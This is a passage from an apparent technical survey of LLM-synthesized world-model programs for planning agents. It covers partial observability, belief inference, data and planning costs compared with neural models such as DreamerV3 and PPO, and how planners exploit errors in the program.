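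With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the 25 public games and finished 20 of them. Without the table and the guidance based on it, it scored 58.2% and finished 12. In one of the failures, the agent had not worked out what a button did and was still rearranging the same pieces after more than 900 actions. After 400 actions per game, the full system scored 66.0%, the version without the table 53.0%, and a version with some random exploration instead of the table 39.5%.

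OPINE-World compares its score of 78.4% with the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 scores alone, but much of that gap has little to do with vocabularies. The same LLM also did far better than 1.5% in an ordinary coding agent, and it beat OPINE-World's score in Schema, which has no such table. The comparison with and without the table is more informative, and it shows a clear benefit from the table.

The developers also gave the program writer the same 757 recorded actions from one game under several conditions and tested the resulting programs on 100,000 new steps. The full system predicted 84% of these steps correctly, compared with 72% without the table and 67% without the English notes. With five programs per condition and standard deviations of 9 to 19 points, these gaps are suggestive at best. A version that had to organize its rules by type of object got only 64%, apparently because many effects involve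 several objects at once.

All this relies on the games being deterministic. If a detector misread the door in one frame out of 20, the table would show mixed results that no new property could explain.

### Partial observability and beliefs

Even a perfect detector picks up only what is in view. An environment is partially observable if the agent's observations leave out part of the state. The standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It has the states, actions, transitions and rewards of a Markov decision process, plus a distribution over initial states and an observation function Z(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

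The agent can't know the state, so it keeps a belief b(s), a probability for each state it might be in. After each action and observation, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum gives the probability of each state the action may have led to, and Z gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. In the tiger problem, the agent can listen before it opens a door, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. It starts with a belief of 50% for each door. After one sound from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left is 85%, and after two it is 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 97%. One sound from each side brings it back to 50%.

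A belief function is the part of a program that lists or samples the hidden states consistent with what the agent has observed. Many systems use a particle filter for this. It keeps a few hundred guesses at the state, called particles, updates each one with the transition function, and gives more weight to those that predict the new observation well.

### Hidden state that the past determines

Sometimes the agent can work out a hidden variable from its history, without using probabilities. If the corridor's display didn't show whether the agent has the key, a program could check whether the agent has ever picked anything up in cell 2. The experts in PoE-World take the whole history as input because a single frame doesn't show how far a jump has progressed. Schema and OPINE-World carry forward a summary of the history instead. Neither method helps with the tiger, because no history shows for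 certain which door it is behind.

Atari games mix both kinds of hidden state. *Mind-Studio* writes one deterministic program per game and sets which rule takes priority when several apply, for instance when the player touches a ladder and a platform at once. To test a program, the researchers hold down one action for eight frames, or 16 in Skiing, in both the program and the real game. A prediction counts as correct if the player ends up on the same pixel in both. The table shows the share of correct predictions on states from random play that the program writer had not seen.

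| Game | Single program | PoE-World | LLM predicts directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Assault | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Skiing | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The single program is far ahead only in Assault. The paper's abstract reports 48.7% for it in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, but these figures cover only the states visited in one planning run with Qwen3-Coder. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the planner, the single program got 0% and PoE-World 11%. In the Qwen3-Coder run, the planner reached five of eight subgoals with either world model, and also when the LLM made the predictions itself.

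The test checks only the player's position, so it is a poor measure of how well a program predicts enemies that move or reappear at random. The researchers acknowledge that their deterministic programs can't represent such events, and that an action that looks safe in the preview may fail in the game. Suppose a route passes five places, each with an independent 25% chance that an enemy reappears on the path. A program that always predicts the most likely outcome will show a clear path every time, but the player will get through unharmed only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

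### Learning from hidden states revealed afterward

A program that handles the tiger or a random respawn needs probabilities. In POMDP Coder, a system by Curtis and colleagues, the LLM writes four short programs, for the initial state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. The programs use Pyro, a Python library for programs that make random choices. A particle filter and a planner then run them. The planner scores actions higher if they lead to reward or reduce the agent's uncertainty.

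The LLM learns from ten human demonstrations and from the agent's own episodes. Unlike the agent, it is given the hidden states after each episode ends, so it can learn the observation program from records of both where the tiger was and what the agent heard.

The system scores a program by coverage, the share of records to which the program gives a probability above zero. WorldCoder's bandit method then chooses which program to repair. Coverage suits an LLM because each failure is a concrete case to which the program gives zero probability. Curtis and colleagues tried measures that compare whole distributions, but found that these led to more overfitting and were harder for the LLM to interpret.

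They also acknowledge that coverage favors programs that spread their predictions too widely. In the tiger problem, coverage is 100% both for a program in which the sound is correct 85% of the time and for one in which it is correct half the time, although listening is useless in the second. Likelihood would distinguish them. If 850 of 1,000 sounds were correct, the log-likelihood would be about −423 for the first program and −693 for the second.

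Curtis and colleagues tested the system on two classic problems, the tiger problem and one in which a rover has to find valuable rocks, and on five tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds where the agent sees only part of the map. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including an LLM that chose actions directly and tables of probabilities estimated from the demonstrations. The tables failed because most starting positions never appeared in ten demonstrations. A version of the system with only demonstrations walked into lava, since no demonstrator had shown what lava does, and a version without demonstrations rarely found out what the key was for.

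The robot test used a Boston Dynamics Spot. In a small room, the apple was always on one of three cabinets. In a large lobby with more than 20 pieces of furniture, it was always on one of five round tables. From the demonstrations, the LLM wrote an initial-state program that placed the apple on the right kind of furniture, so the robot searched there first. A robot that assumed the apple could be anywhere still found it in all ten trials in the small room and in eight of ten in the lobby, so the learned belief about the apple's location mainly saved time.

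Only the apple's position was hidden from the robot, and finding the apple revealed it. In a more complex task, someone would have to label the hidden states, install extra cameras or let the robot explore everything afterward.

### Learning from observations alone

Six and colleagues removed this advantage in 2026. Their system, Pinductor, has an LLM write the same four kinds of program, but the LLM never sees a hidden state, even after the episode. It gets a task description and a list of the fields in a state, such as the grid, the agent's position and direction, and the object it carries. Giving the classes in this list meaningless names had no detectable effect on the programs, but performance fell as the researchers withheld more information about what things mean.

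Pinductor has no hidden states to compare with, so it tests whether a program's beliefs explain the observations. It runs a particle filter on each recorded trajectory and measures the distance d between the observation each particle predicts and the real one. In MiniGrid, d depends on differences in the visible grid, the agent's direction and the object it carries. Each particle gets a weight proportional to exp(−d/κ), where the constant κ sets how quickly the weight falls as d grows. With κ = 1, a particle at distance 2 has about 14% of the weight of one whose prediction matches exactly. If the filter required an exact match, a single wrong detail could eliminate every particle.

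The program's score is the average logarithm of this fit, taken after the filter has reweighted the particles, which makes the score lenient. If one particle in 100 predicts the next observation perfectly and the rest are far off, the filter gives nearly all the weight to the good one, and the program scores almost as well as if all 100 had been right. An ordinary log-likelihood would be lower by log 100 ≈ 4.6. Like coverage, the score does little to penalize programs whose predictions are spread too widely, unless they are spread so widely that no particle comes close.

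Pinductor also started from ten trajectories per task. It performed about as well as POMDP Coder, which had access to the hidden states, in MiniGrid, Minesweeper and a partially hidden version of Blocks World, a puzzle about stacks of blocks. It was also competitive with DreamerV3 and another neural agent that had trained on 330 times as many episodes. During play, it assigned increasing probability to the true state. Better LLMs wrote better models, which suggests that much of the missing information came from what the LLM already knew about such tasks.

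### Beliefs about text

The observation function is much harder to write for text environments because the same fact can be worded in many ways. In *PatchWorld*, the LLM writes a program that predicts how an action changes the belief, turns the new belief into text, and corrects the belief when the real text arrives. When the agent opens a drawer, the program may predict an apple inside. If the game then reports that the drawer is empty, the program has to remove the apple from the belief. The belief is a single data structure rather than a set of weighted guesses. In the word-guessing game Wordle, it can be the list of words still possible.

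The LLM receives up to 60 recorded steps, chosen so that each type of action appears with both successes and failures. The system accepts a repair only if it improves predictions on separate validation trajectories, which guards against special-casing. The researchers then used the programs in seven text environments. An LLM proposed a few actions, the world model predicted the text that would follow each one, and the LLM chose one of the actions. The table shows the overlap between predicted and actual words, from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks completed, both averaged over the seven environments.

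| Source of predictions | Word overlap | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.4% |
| LLM | 0.64 | 75.7% |
| LLM fine-tuned on the records | 0.85 | 63.5% |
| WorldCoder | 0.63 | 64.4% |
| PoE-World | 0.63 | 69.3% |
| POMDP Coder, adapted to text | 0.50 | 74.5% |
| Belief program | 0.57 | 76.4% |
| Belief program with stored text | 0.69 | 72.9% |

The belief program did best, but it led an agent with no world model by only two points. All scores in the Maze environment are multiples of one sixth, which suggests there were very few test mazes. If there were six, a single maze would change a method's average by 2.4 points. In AlfWorld, the belief program completed 6% of tasks and the agent without a world model completed 17.5%, even though a belief about hidden objects should help an agent search drawers and cupboards for household objects.

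The last row adds deliberate special-casing, in the form of a lookup table of texts from the training data that is used whenever the same observation and action come up again. The table raised the word overlap from 0.57 to 0.69 but lowered the share of completed tasks, although most of that drop comes from Maze. The fine-tuned LLM had by far the best word overlap but completed the fewest tasks, so a model can match the text well without predicting what matters for a decision.

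### Filling in hidden cards

The written rules of a card game specify the transitions and the odds of each deal, but not which cards the other players hold. Half of the ten games that Lehrach and colleagues used hide information from the players. For these games, their LLM also writes an inference function, which takes a player's observations and actions and returns a possible history of the game, including what was hidden from that player. The planner can then search from several such histories as if nothing were hidden.

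In the "closed deck" version, the LLM learns without seeing the hidden cards. Six and colleagues explain that the function that samples a hidden history must then produce one that reproduces the player's observations exactly. In a game with a jack, a queen and a king, a player who holds the king can check that the function gives the opponent one of the other two cards. But a function that always chose the jack would also pass this test, and a planner relying on it would ignore the possibility that the opponent holds the queen.

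The rules also don't determine the right belief after the opponent has acted. In Kuhn poker, the standard game with these three cards, an opponent who plays well sometimes bluffs with the jack but never opens the betting with the queen. A player with the king can therefore infer from an opening bet that the opponent has the jack. To make this inference, a belief function needs a model of how the opponent plays as well as the rules.

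*PatchWorld* adapted Lehrach and colleagues' method to its text environments. The resulting programs reached a word overlap of only 0.29, and the agent completed 69.3% of tasks. This isn't surprising, because the method was designed for games with written rules and exact observations.

### Chance in the world and errors in the sensor

In a POMDP, random events in the world belong in the transition function and sensor errors in the observation function, but the two can look the same for a step or two. In the tiger problem, the tiger never moves, but the agent mishears 15% of the time, so two consecutive sounds come from different sides 25.5% of the time. A program that models hearing as perfect and moves the tiger to the other room 25.5% of the time when the agent listens would predict the same rate of disagreement. An agent planning with that program would trust the latest sound completely,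 and if it acted after one sound, it would open the tiger's door 15% of the time.

Longer sequences distinguish the two programs. If the tiger stays put, most sounds keep coming from the same side, while a wandering tiger would eventually be heard equally often on both. In the corridor, the agent could try to walk through the door. It would get through if the detector had misread an open door, but not if the door had shut.

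POMDP Coder can separate these causes directly because it has access to the hidden states afterward. Pinductor has to infer them from sequences of observations. Its tolerance for mismatched observations should make the filter more robust to sensor errors, but this tolerance is part of the scoring method, not an error rate learned from the sensor.

No experiment seems to vary the amount of sensor noise. Six and colleagues compare results across tasks, LLMs and amounts of background information. In MiniGrid, the agent sees only part of the grid, but sees that part correctly. In the tiger problem, the sound is wrong 15% of the time in every run. The Spot robot's object detector presumably made mistakes, but Curtis and colleagues varied the room and the apple's position, not the quality of the detector.

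## Data needs and planning speed compared with neural models

Researchers often describe synthesized world models as efficient, but this can refer to four different costs. An agent has to act in the environment to collect records, an LLM has to turn those records into code, a computer has to run the code for each simulated step, and a planner has to simulate many steps before each decision. The total time is roughly

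E·t_env + C·t_LLM + D·K·t_step,

where E is the number of actions the agent takes to learn the model, C is the number of LLM calls, D is the number of decisions and K is the number of simulated steps per decision. Each t is the time for one action, call or simulated step, so the planning time for one decision is K·t_step.

A neural world model trained from scratch needs no LLM calls, but E is usually very large. An LLM that predicts each next state itself needs few actions or none, but t_step is then the time one LLM call takes. Writing a program keeps both E and t_step small, but requires some LLM calls at the start.

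### Actions in the environment and calls to the LLM

The largest reported saving in actions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Tang and colleagues gave WorldCoder only the goal "win the game", and it built its program from the first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps, at least 20,000 times as many, to learn levels with two boxes. Building the program used about 400,000 LLM tokens, which cost about $15 in early 2024. The program also worked on levels with more boxes, although WorldCoder's simple planner couldn't solve those with five or more.

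Whether it is worth paying $15 to save a million actions depends on how much time and money each action takes. If a robot needs five seconds per action, 50 actions take about four minutes and a million take 58 days. If a Sokoban simulator runs 10,000 moves per second, a million moves take less than two minutes, and deep reinforcement learning may well be the cheaper option.

An agent that consults an LLM before every action would soon use as many tokens as WorldCoder. At 2,000 tokens per action, it would reach 400,000 tokens after 200 actions.

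WorldCoder also needs fewer actions because it requires the program to make the goal reachable. The program must predict that some sequence of actions leads from the start of the episode to a positive reward and ends the episode there. If the agent has never earned a reward, the LLM must guess what might earn one, such as touching a key, and the planner then tries it. This requirement made little difference in Sokoban, because random moves already earn some rewards. In MiniGrid, where rewards are rare, WorldCoder needed it to learn the harder environments from scratch.

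### Time per simulated step and per plan

Dainese and colleagues compared the speed of their programs with that of GPT-4 Turbo on ten recorded steps in each of three environments. The LLM received the environment's description and some examples, and had to predict the next observation directly.

| Environment | GPT-4 Turbo, per step | Program, per step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 2.2 s | 0.00005 s | 44,000 |
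| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 6.1 s | 0.0001 s | 61,000 |
| Humanoid | 146.7 s | 0.0001 s | 1.5 million |

The program is thus four to six orders of magnitude faster. The gap is largest for the humanoid because the LLM has to write out all 376 numbers in each observation. None of GPT-4 Turbo's predictions was accurate. The program it wrote for the humanoid was also poor, with an accuracy of 0.43, and a planner using it did hardly better than random actions.

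These speed differences determine whether planning is practical. For environments with a short list of actions, Dainese and colleagues' planner runs 25 simulations per decision, each with a rollout of up to 100 steps. The maximum of 2,500 simulated steps takes about an eighth of a second with the CartPole program and about an hour and a half with GPT-4 Turbo.

For continuous actions, the planner is the cross-entropy method (CEM). It samples 1,000 random action sequences, keeps the 100 that do best in the world model, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 20 times. With sequences of 100 steps, one plan takes 1,000 × 100 × 20 = 2 million simulated steps. At the speeds in the table, one plan for HalfCheetah would take 141 days with GPT-4 Turbo and 200 seconds with the program. Even the program is too slow for a robot that has to react immediately, unless the planner searches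 less or runs many simulations in parallel.

Schwoebel and colleagues found a similar ratio on a laptop with a small local LLM. In their simulated software project, the program ran 14,997 steps per second and the LLM ran 0.32. Over 20 steps, the programs for three such environments matched the true environment exactly in all 24 rollouts, while the LLM's predictions matched it in none. Planning with the program also gave better results than planning with the LLM's predictions. But the LLM had written these programs from the full text of the rules, so the result does not show how well it could have learned the rules from records.

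These timings compare programs with LLMs, not with neural world models like DreamerV3, which are much smaller than LLMs and can process thousands of states at once on a graphics processor. Programs probably have a far smaller speed advantage over these models, and a slow program may have none.

### Atari scores and training time

Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared PoE-World with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that learns which actions to take without building a world model. PoE-World and WorldCoder started with demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames and then trained for at most 3,000 steps. The altered version of Pong has three balls and three opponents.

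| Agent | Pong | Pong, altered | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLM chooses each action | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

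A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points. After 100,000 steps, PPO loses without winning a point, while PoE-World loses about 21 to 9. After 20 million steps, PPO wins about 21 to 4. PPO overtakes PoE-World after more than a million steps, so PoE-World is the better choice only if the agent can't play for that long.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the 100 points are for picking up a key, which only PoE-World did. The player never reached the key in the demonstration. Getting there takes at least 100 actions with eight options each, which gives at least 8¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues' planner splits the problem up. It builds a graph of situations, defined by which objects the player is touching, and uses the world model to test whether the player can get from each situation to every other. It then finds the shortest route to the key and works out the button presses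 for one part of the route at a time, preferring moves that bring the player closer to the next object.

This planner is given the key as its goal, whereas PPO gets no reward until it happens to touch the key. PPO's result of zero therefore partly reflects the difficulty of finding a rare reward by chance, not only its lack of a world model. The comparison with WorldCoder is fairer because WorldCoder used the same planner and goal. Its program let the player fly around the map, so its plans were useless in the real game.

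The 100 points also overstate PoE-World's reliability. Its planner reached the key in 5 of 9 tries in the original game and 4 of 9 in the altered one. Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran the planner three times on each learned world model and counted the repeated runs as part of training. If each try has a 5/9 chance of success and the tries are independent, at least one of three succeeds 91% of the time.

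Although PPO trains on 20 million steps, it could plausibly finish before PoE-World finishes planning. Learning a PoE-World model took about eight hours and $20 of LLM use. The planner usually finished within another 24 hours, using up to 100 processors at a time to build the graph. PPO's steps would take more than 11 days at the game's normal speed, but an emulator runs many times faster.

An agent can avoid most of this planning by training inside the program. Piriyakulkij and colleagues first trained PPO in PoE-World's model of Pong and then in the real game. With this pretraining, PPO needed 200,000 real steps to do better than random play, rather than a million. The final agent picks its actions directly, so it needs neither the program nor a planner during play.

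ProDVI uses programs in a similarly limited way. It needs only rough programs, and only to pretrain a value network, a neural network that estimates the reward an agent can still expect from a given state. Program errors should matter less here than in planning, because later training on real experience can correct the network's estimates.

### Continuous control

Programs do less well against neural methods when states and actions are continuous. Dainese and colleagues compared their programs with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a reinforcement-learning method that learns from recorded steps without acting. Both used the same recordings, which in most cases contained no more than 1,000 steps. The table shows average returns (higher is better) in seven of the 18 environments. The first three have discrete actions, and the other four have continuous ones.

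| Environment | Random | CQL | Planner with GPT-4 Turbo's program | Planner with the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | −798.5 | −740 | −408.8 | −124.5 |
| CartPole | 24.4 | 317.6 | 310.4 | 494 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −295 | −494.2 | −500 |
| Pendulum | −1,122.8 | −1,218.2 | −739.8 | −373.6 |
| InvertedPendulum | 8.3 | 66.7 | 10.9 | 42.5 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 278 | 11.5 | 334.7 |
| Ant | −33.2 | 998 | 896.8 | 1,304.7 |

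CQL did better than GPT-4 Turbo's programs in 10 of the 12 continuous environments. The exceptions were Pendulum, which has simple equations, and Reacher, where the difference was tiny. In the discrete environments the results were mixed, though the programs were clearly ahead in Taxi.

The last column shows that some bad results come from the planner rather than the program. In Acrobot, the planner scored −500 even when it simulated its moves in the real environment, so a perfect program wouldn't have helped. In InvertedPendulum, CQL beat the planner even when the planner used the real environment. Dainese and colleagues deliberately chose simple planners with default settings.

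CQL was also at a disadvantage, because researchers usually train such methods on about a million recorded steps per task, a thousand times as many as here. With so little data, CQL overfitted almost immediately, and in Pendulum it did worse than random actions. It still won most of the continuous tasks, where the LLM had to write a substitute for a full physics engine in fewer than 100 lines of Python.

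*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) gets better results on continuous control by leaving less to the LLM. For each task, people supply a small set of possible forms for the dynamics. In a block-pushing task, for example, the block may keep sliding after a push or stop at once, and it may move only on contact or respond to every action. Three two-way choices like these give eight candidate forms.

VisualPatchWorld runs short experiments in the simulator to choose among candidate forms for the dynamics. It then fits the constants in the chosen form, such as how strongly the agent responds to a command, by minimizing prediction error over many steps rather than one. In the reported experiments, no LLM writes any of the dynamics code.

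The test covers four tasks with 50 starting positions each, and each goal is 25 steps away. Bai adapted several earlier program-writing systems to these tasks and gave them the same data and planner. The table shows the percentage of goals reached. LeWM and DINO-WM are neural latent models, which compress camera images into lists of numbers and predict how those numbers change.

| World model | Navigation | Arm reaching | Pushing | Cube handling | Average |
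|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 87 | 86 | 96 | 74 | 85.8 |
| DINO-WM | 100 | 79 | 74 | 86 | 84.8 |
| WorldCoder | 60 | 6 | 0 | 74 | 35.0 |
| POMDP Coder | 98 | 18 | 0 | 66 | 45.5 |
| VisualPatchWorld, exact state | 96 | 72 | 22 | 86 | 69.0 |
| VisualPatchWorld, state from images | 96 | 60 | 22 | 66 | 61.0 |
| True physics engine | 100 | 100 | 96 | 94 | 97.5 |

VisualPatchWorld beats the LLM-written programs by a wide margin, and much of the gap comes from the choice of model form. In arm reaching, WorldCoder's program updates the fingertip's position directly, while VisualPatchWorld models the joint angles and computes the fingertip's position from them. The improvement is real, but VisualPatchWorld chose the correct form from a list that people had prepared.

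The neural models still do better on average, even though they learn from images and VisualPatchWorld learns its dynamics from the simulator's exact state. Because of this difference, Bai treats the neural models' scores as a reference rather than a direct comparison. Nearly all of the gap comes from the pushing task, without which VisualPatchWorld with the exact state averages 84.7% and LeWM averages 82.3%.

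Letting the true physics engine recheck the most promising 30% of candidate plans raises the score for pushing from 22% to 96%. The planner then needs 2,700 engine rollouts per plan instead of 9,000. This reduction is useful when an accurate but slow simulator is available, but an agent in an unknown environment doesn't have one.

VisualPatchWorld uses the same expert trajectories as LeWM and also runs its own experiments in the simulator, so these results don't show that programs need less data for continuous control.

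### Rules, state variables and prior knowledge

In most of these comparisons, the program-writing agent gets information that the neural method has to learn. WorldCoder and PoE-World got ready-made lists of objects. Dainese and colleagues supplied descriptions, up to about 4,600 tokens long, that explained what each number in an observation means and how the agent earns rewards.

They also tested whether a description can make up for missing data. They collected ten trajectories from their simplified version of *Read to Fight Monsters*, all ending in defeat, so the data never included the reward for winning. GPT-4's program still predicted that reward correctly because the game's description mentions it. A neural network trained only on those ten trajectories could not have learned it.

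Schwoebel and colleagues measured the same effect by taking the rules away. They trained a small neural network on random play in the software-project environment and gave it the same tests as the LLM-written programs. The table shows the share of exact predictions.

| Model | Information | Normal quantities | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | written rules, no records | 100% | 100% |
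| Neural network | 10,000 records | 50% | 0% |
| Program | 1,000 records | 43% | 43% |
| Neural network | 1,000 records | 40% | 0% |

When the written rules were available, the program scored perfectly and the network seemed far worse. When both had to learn from the same 1,000 records, the program was only three points ahead at normal quantities. At ten times those quantities, the program kept its score while the network's fell to zero. A rule like "add a quarter of the debt" applies to any number, but nothing ensures that a network fitted to small numbers will extend the pattern correctly. A second network with twice the capacity and a better training method did no better.

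A separate test by Schwoebel and colleagues has the same imbalance, because one agent starts with rules that the other has to learn. On a small MiniGrid task with a key and a door, DreamerV3 needed 9,640 interactions before it first succeeded, while the agent with the written rules needed none. The researchers describe this as a difference in scope rather than a contest.

Prior knowledge is harder to remove because it's inside the LLM. Sokoban dates from 1982, and Tang and colleagues say GPT-4 almost certainly knew it. The 50 actions therefore measure how quickly WorldCoder recognized a familiar game and got the details right, not how quickly it can learn a new one. Likewise, Dainese and colleagues noticed that some constants in the generated CartPole program matched code available online, although the logic differed.

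To test whether this knowledge was enough by itself, Tang and colleagues ran ReAct, an agent in which an LLM reasons in text before each action. It used the same pretrained knowledge but solved only 15% (±8 points) of basic Sokoban levels. So in early 2024, an LLM that knew the rules of Sokoban still needed a program and a planner to play it well.

This knowledge is an advantage for someone choosing a method, since an LLM already has it when the project begins. But a result from a famous game is a misleading forecast for an environment nobody has written about. The drop from 100% to 43% when the rules were missing gives a better idea of what to expect there, at least for small LLMs learning from random play.

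### Whether a strong agent needs the program

LLMs have since become much better at acting without a program. The best evidence is Rodionov's July 2026 comparison on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, because the benchmark measures data efficiency directly. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent that kept only written notes needed about as many actions as people, and maintaining and testing a program raised the score by only about three to seven points.

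This shows only that the agent had little need for a complete simulator. Code may still have helped, since the agent with notes could run short programs.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests general models on games that aren't public. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in its standard test setup and 99.9% in a second setup that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. In March, the best general model had scored below 1%.

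The change of setup therefore added 37 points, far more than Rodionov's agents gained from maintaining a program. The two results come from different LLMs and different games, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that keeping good track of past observations, whether in written notes or in a program, can provide much of the data efficiency that researchers once attributed to the program itself.

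Notes can't replace a program when a planner needs to simulate many steps. In many ARC-AGI-3 games, a strong LLM can apparently find a good plan by reasoning through a few possibilities, but the CEM planner for HalfCheetah compares 20,000 sequences of 100 steps to make a single plan. An LLM would take months to simulate those in text, while even a mediocre program does it in minutes.

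## What a planner does with errors in the program

Model exploitation happens when a planner chooses a plan because the world model wrongly predicts that it will do well. Comparing more plans makes this more likely. Suppose an error in the program makes one action sequence in a thousand look much better than it is. A person who tries one sequence at random will almost never run into the error. But a planner that compares 20,000 sequences will find about 20 that benefit from it, and will pick one of them if it appears to beat every plan that really works.

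### A shortcut through the shut door

Suppose the LLM got everything in the corridor right except that it left the door out of the rule for moving:

```python
if 0 <= target <= 5:
    cell = target
```

This program reproduces every record in which nobody walked into the shut door, including all seven steps of a successful run. It is wrong on only 2 of the 56 reachable state-action pairs, namely going right from cell 3 while the door is shut, with or without the key. But breadth-first search returns a plan of going right five times. This is the only one of the 1,024 five-action sequences that reaches the goal in the program, so the search always finds it. The seven-action plan that works in the real corridor also works in the program, but the search stops before reaching plans that long. An agent following the five-action plan in the real corridor walks to cell 3 and bumps into the door twice.

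If the program has the door check but lacks the rule that toggling opens the door, it is wrong on only one state-action pair, toggling in cell 3 with the key and the door shut. The planner searches the eight states it can reach in the program and finds no plan.

Without the door check, the program predicts an opportunity that doesn't exist. An agent that keeps learning usually discovers this kind of error quickly, because its plan leads to the step where the program is wrong. Here the outcome of the fourth action already contradicts the prediction. Leaving out the toggle rule hides a real opportunity, and that error can last much longer because the agent's plans give it no reason to try the toggle. The program without the toggle rule would fail WorldCoder's requirement that the goal be reachable, but the program without the door check would meet it.

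Published runs contain false opportunities of this kind. In WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge, the player can fly, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that the program also includes a nonexistent ability to fire bullets. In one Schema run, the program made refueling stations reusable.

### When the program and the environment rank plans differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let T be the true transition function and T̂ the one in the world model. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is its expected discounted reward. The two transition functions are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ such that

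J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T̂(π′) > J_T̂(π).

The two policies rank in opposite order in the environment and in the world model. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the seven-action plan is worth 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 both in the environment and in the program without the door check. Always going right is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 in that program but 0 in the environment.

The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable if the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously. If a tiny change to those probabilities raises the expected reward in the world model but lowers it in the environment, the policies before and after the change are a reversal. To avoid reversals, both rewards must rise and fall together under every small change. The paper shows that this happens only if the world model ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. The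 result still holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones.

Breadth-first search compares a finite number of fixed plans, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under mild conditions, for any finite set of policies there is an imperfect reward function that never reverses their true ranking. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for transition functions. Some finite sets of plans may therefore be safe from such reversals, but the same conditions don't guarantee it.

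A reversal can also be harmless. The two policies may differ by a tiny amount, or both may be so bad that no planner would choose either. The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if both differences in value exceed it. Let δ be the largest distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions for any state and action, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, no reversal exceeds ε as long as the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

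H = ½ · [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon H is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so a model needs to be about 100 times as accurate to plan ten times as far.

For deterministic programs, this guarantee is nearly useless. If such a program predicts even one next state wrong, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap there, so δ = 1 and H = 1 + ε. A program with one mistake in a million transitions therefore gets the same guarantee as a program that is always wrong. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 and the theorem rules out only reversals larger than 9, although no plan in the corridor can earn more than 1. Predicting the harm from an error in the code requires knowing which transitions are wrong and whether the planner will use them.

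### Accurate programs with poor returns

Accuracy on recorded steps doesn't contain this information. Dainese and colleagues compared it with a normalized return,

(return with the program − return of random play) / (return with the true environment − return of random play),

where the same planner uses the program or the true environment. A value of 1 means that the program is as useful to the planner as the real thing, and 0 means that planning with it is no better than acting at random. In their 18 environments, average accuracy was always higher than average normalized return. GPT-4 Turbo's GIF-MCTS programs, for example, had an accuracy of 0.91 and a return of 0.81 with discrete actions, and 0.40 and 0.26 with continuous ones. The gap itself is hard to interpret, because a useless program scores about 0 on return but can still score about 0.33 on accuracy.

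Their results on the simplified *Read to Fight Monsters* are clearer. Each return is an average over ten episodes.

| LLM and number of calls | Method | Accuracy | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.58 | −0.11 ± 0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B, 50 calls | WorldCoder, reimplemented | 0.23 | −0.11 ± 0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | GIF-MCTS | 0.71 | 0.31 ± 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 10 calls | WorldCoder, reimplemented | 0.33 | 0.22 ± 0.18 |
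| GPT-4 Turbo, 50 calls | GIF-MCTS | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 50 calls | WorldCoder, reimplemented | 0.64 | −0.06 ± 0.12 |

Only the perfect program matched the true simulator. With Llama 3, programs of very different accuracy were equally useless, and one with an accuracy of 0.64 did no better than random play.

Dainese and colleagues often traced the gap to end states that the program failed to predict. Ten trajectories of 100 steps contain at most ten end states in 1,000 records. A program that gets all ten endings and their rewards wrong, and everything else right, still has an accuracy of about 0.993. But if the only reward comes at the end, the program never predicts a reward, so the planner has no basis for choosing between actions. Because this error hides a real reward, model exploitation, in which the planner pursues a false one, can't explain the whole gap.

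PoE-World shows the opposite pattern, with hard constraints that improve planning but leave accuracy unchanged. The constraints describe physically plausible scenes, such as the player's feet lining up with the top of a conveyor belt or the player's body being centered on a rope. Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran the planner with and without them.

| Game | Planning successes, without → with constraints | Accuracy on whole observations, without → with |
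|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2 of 9 → 5 of 9 | 0.30 → 0.31 |
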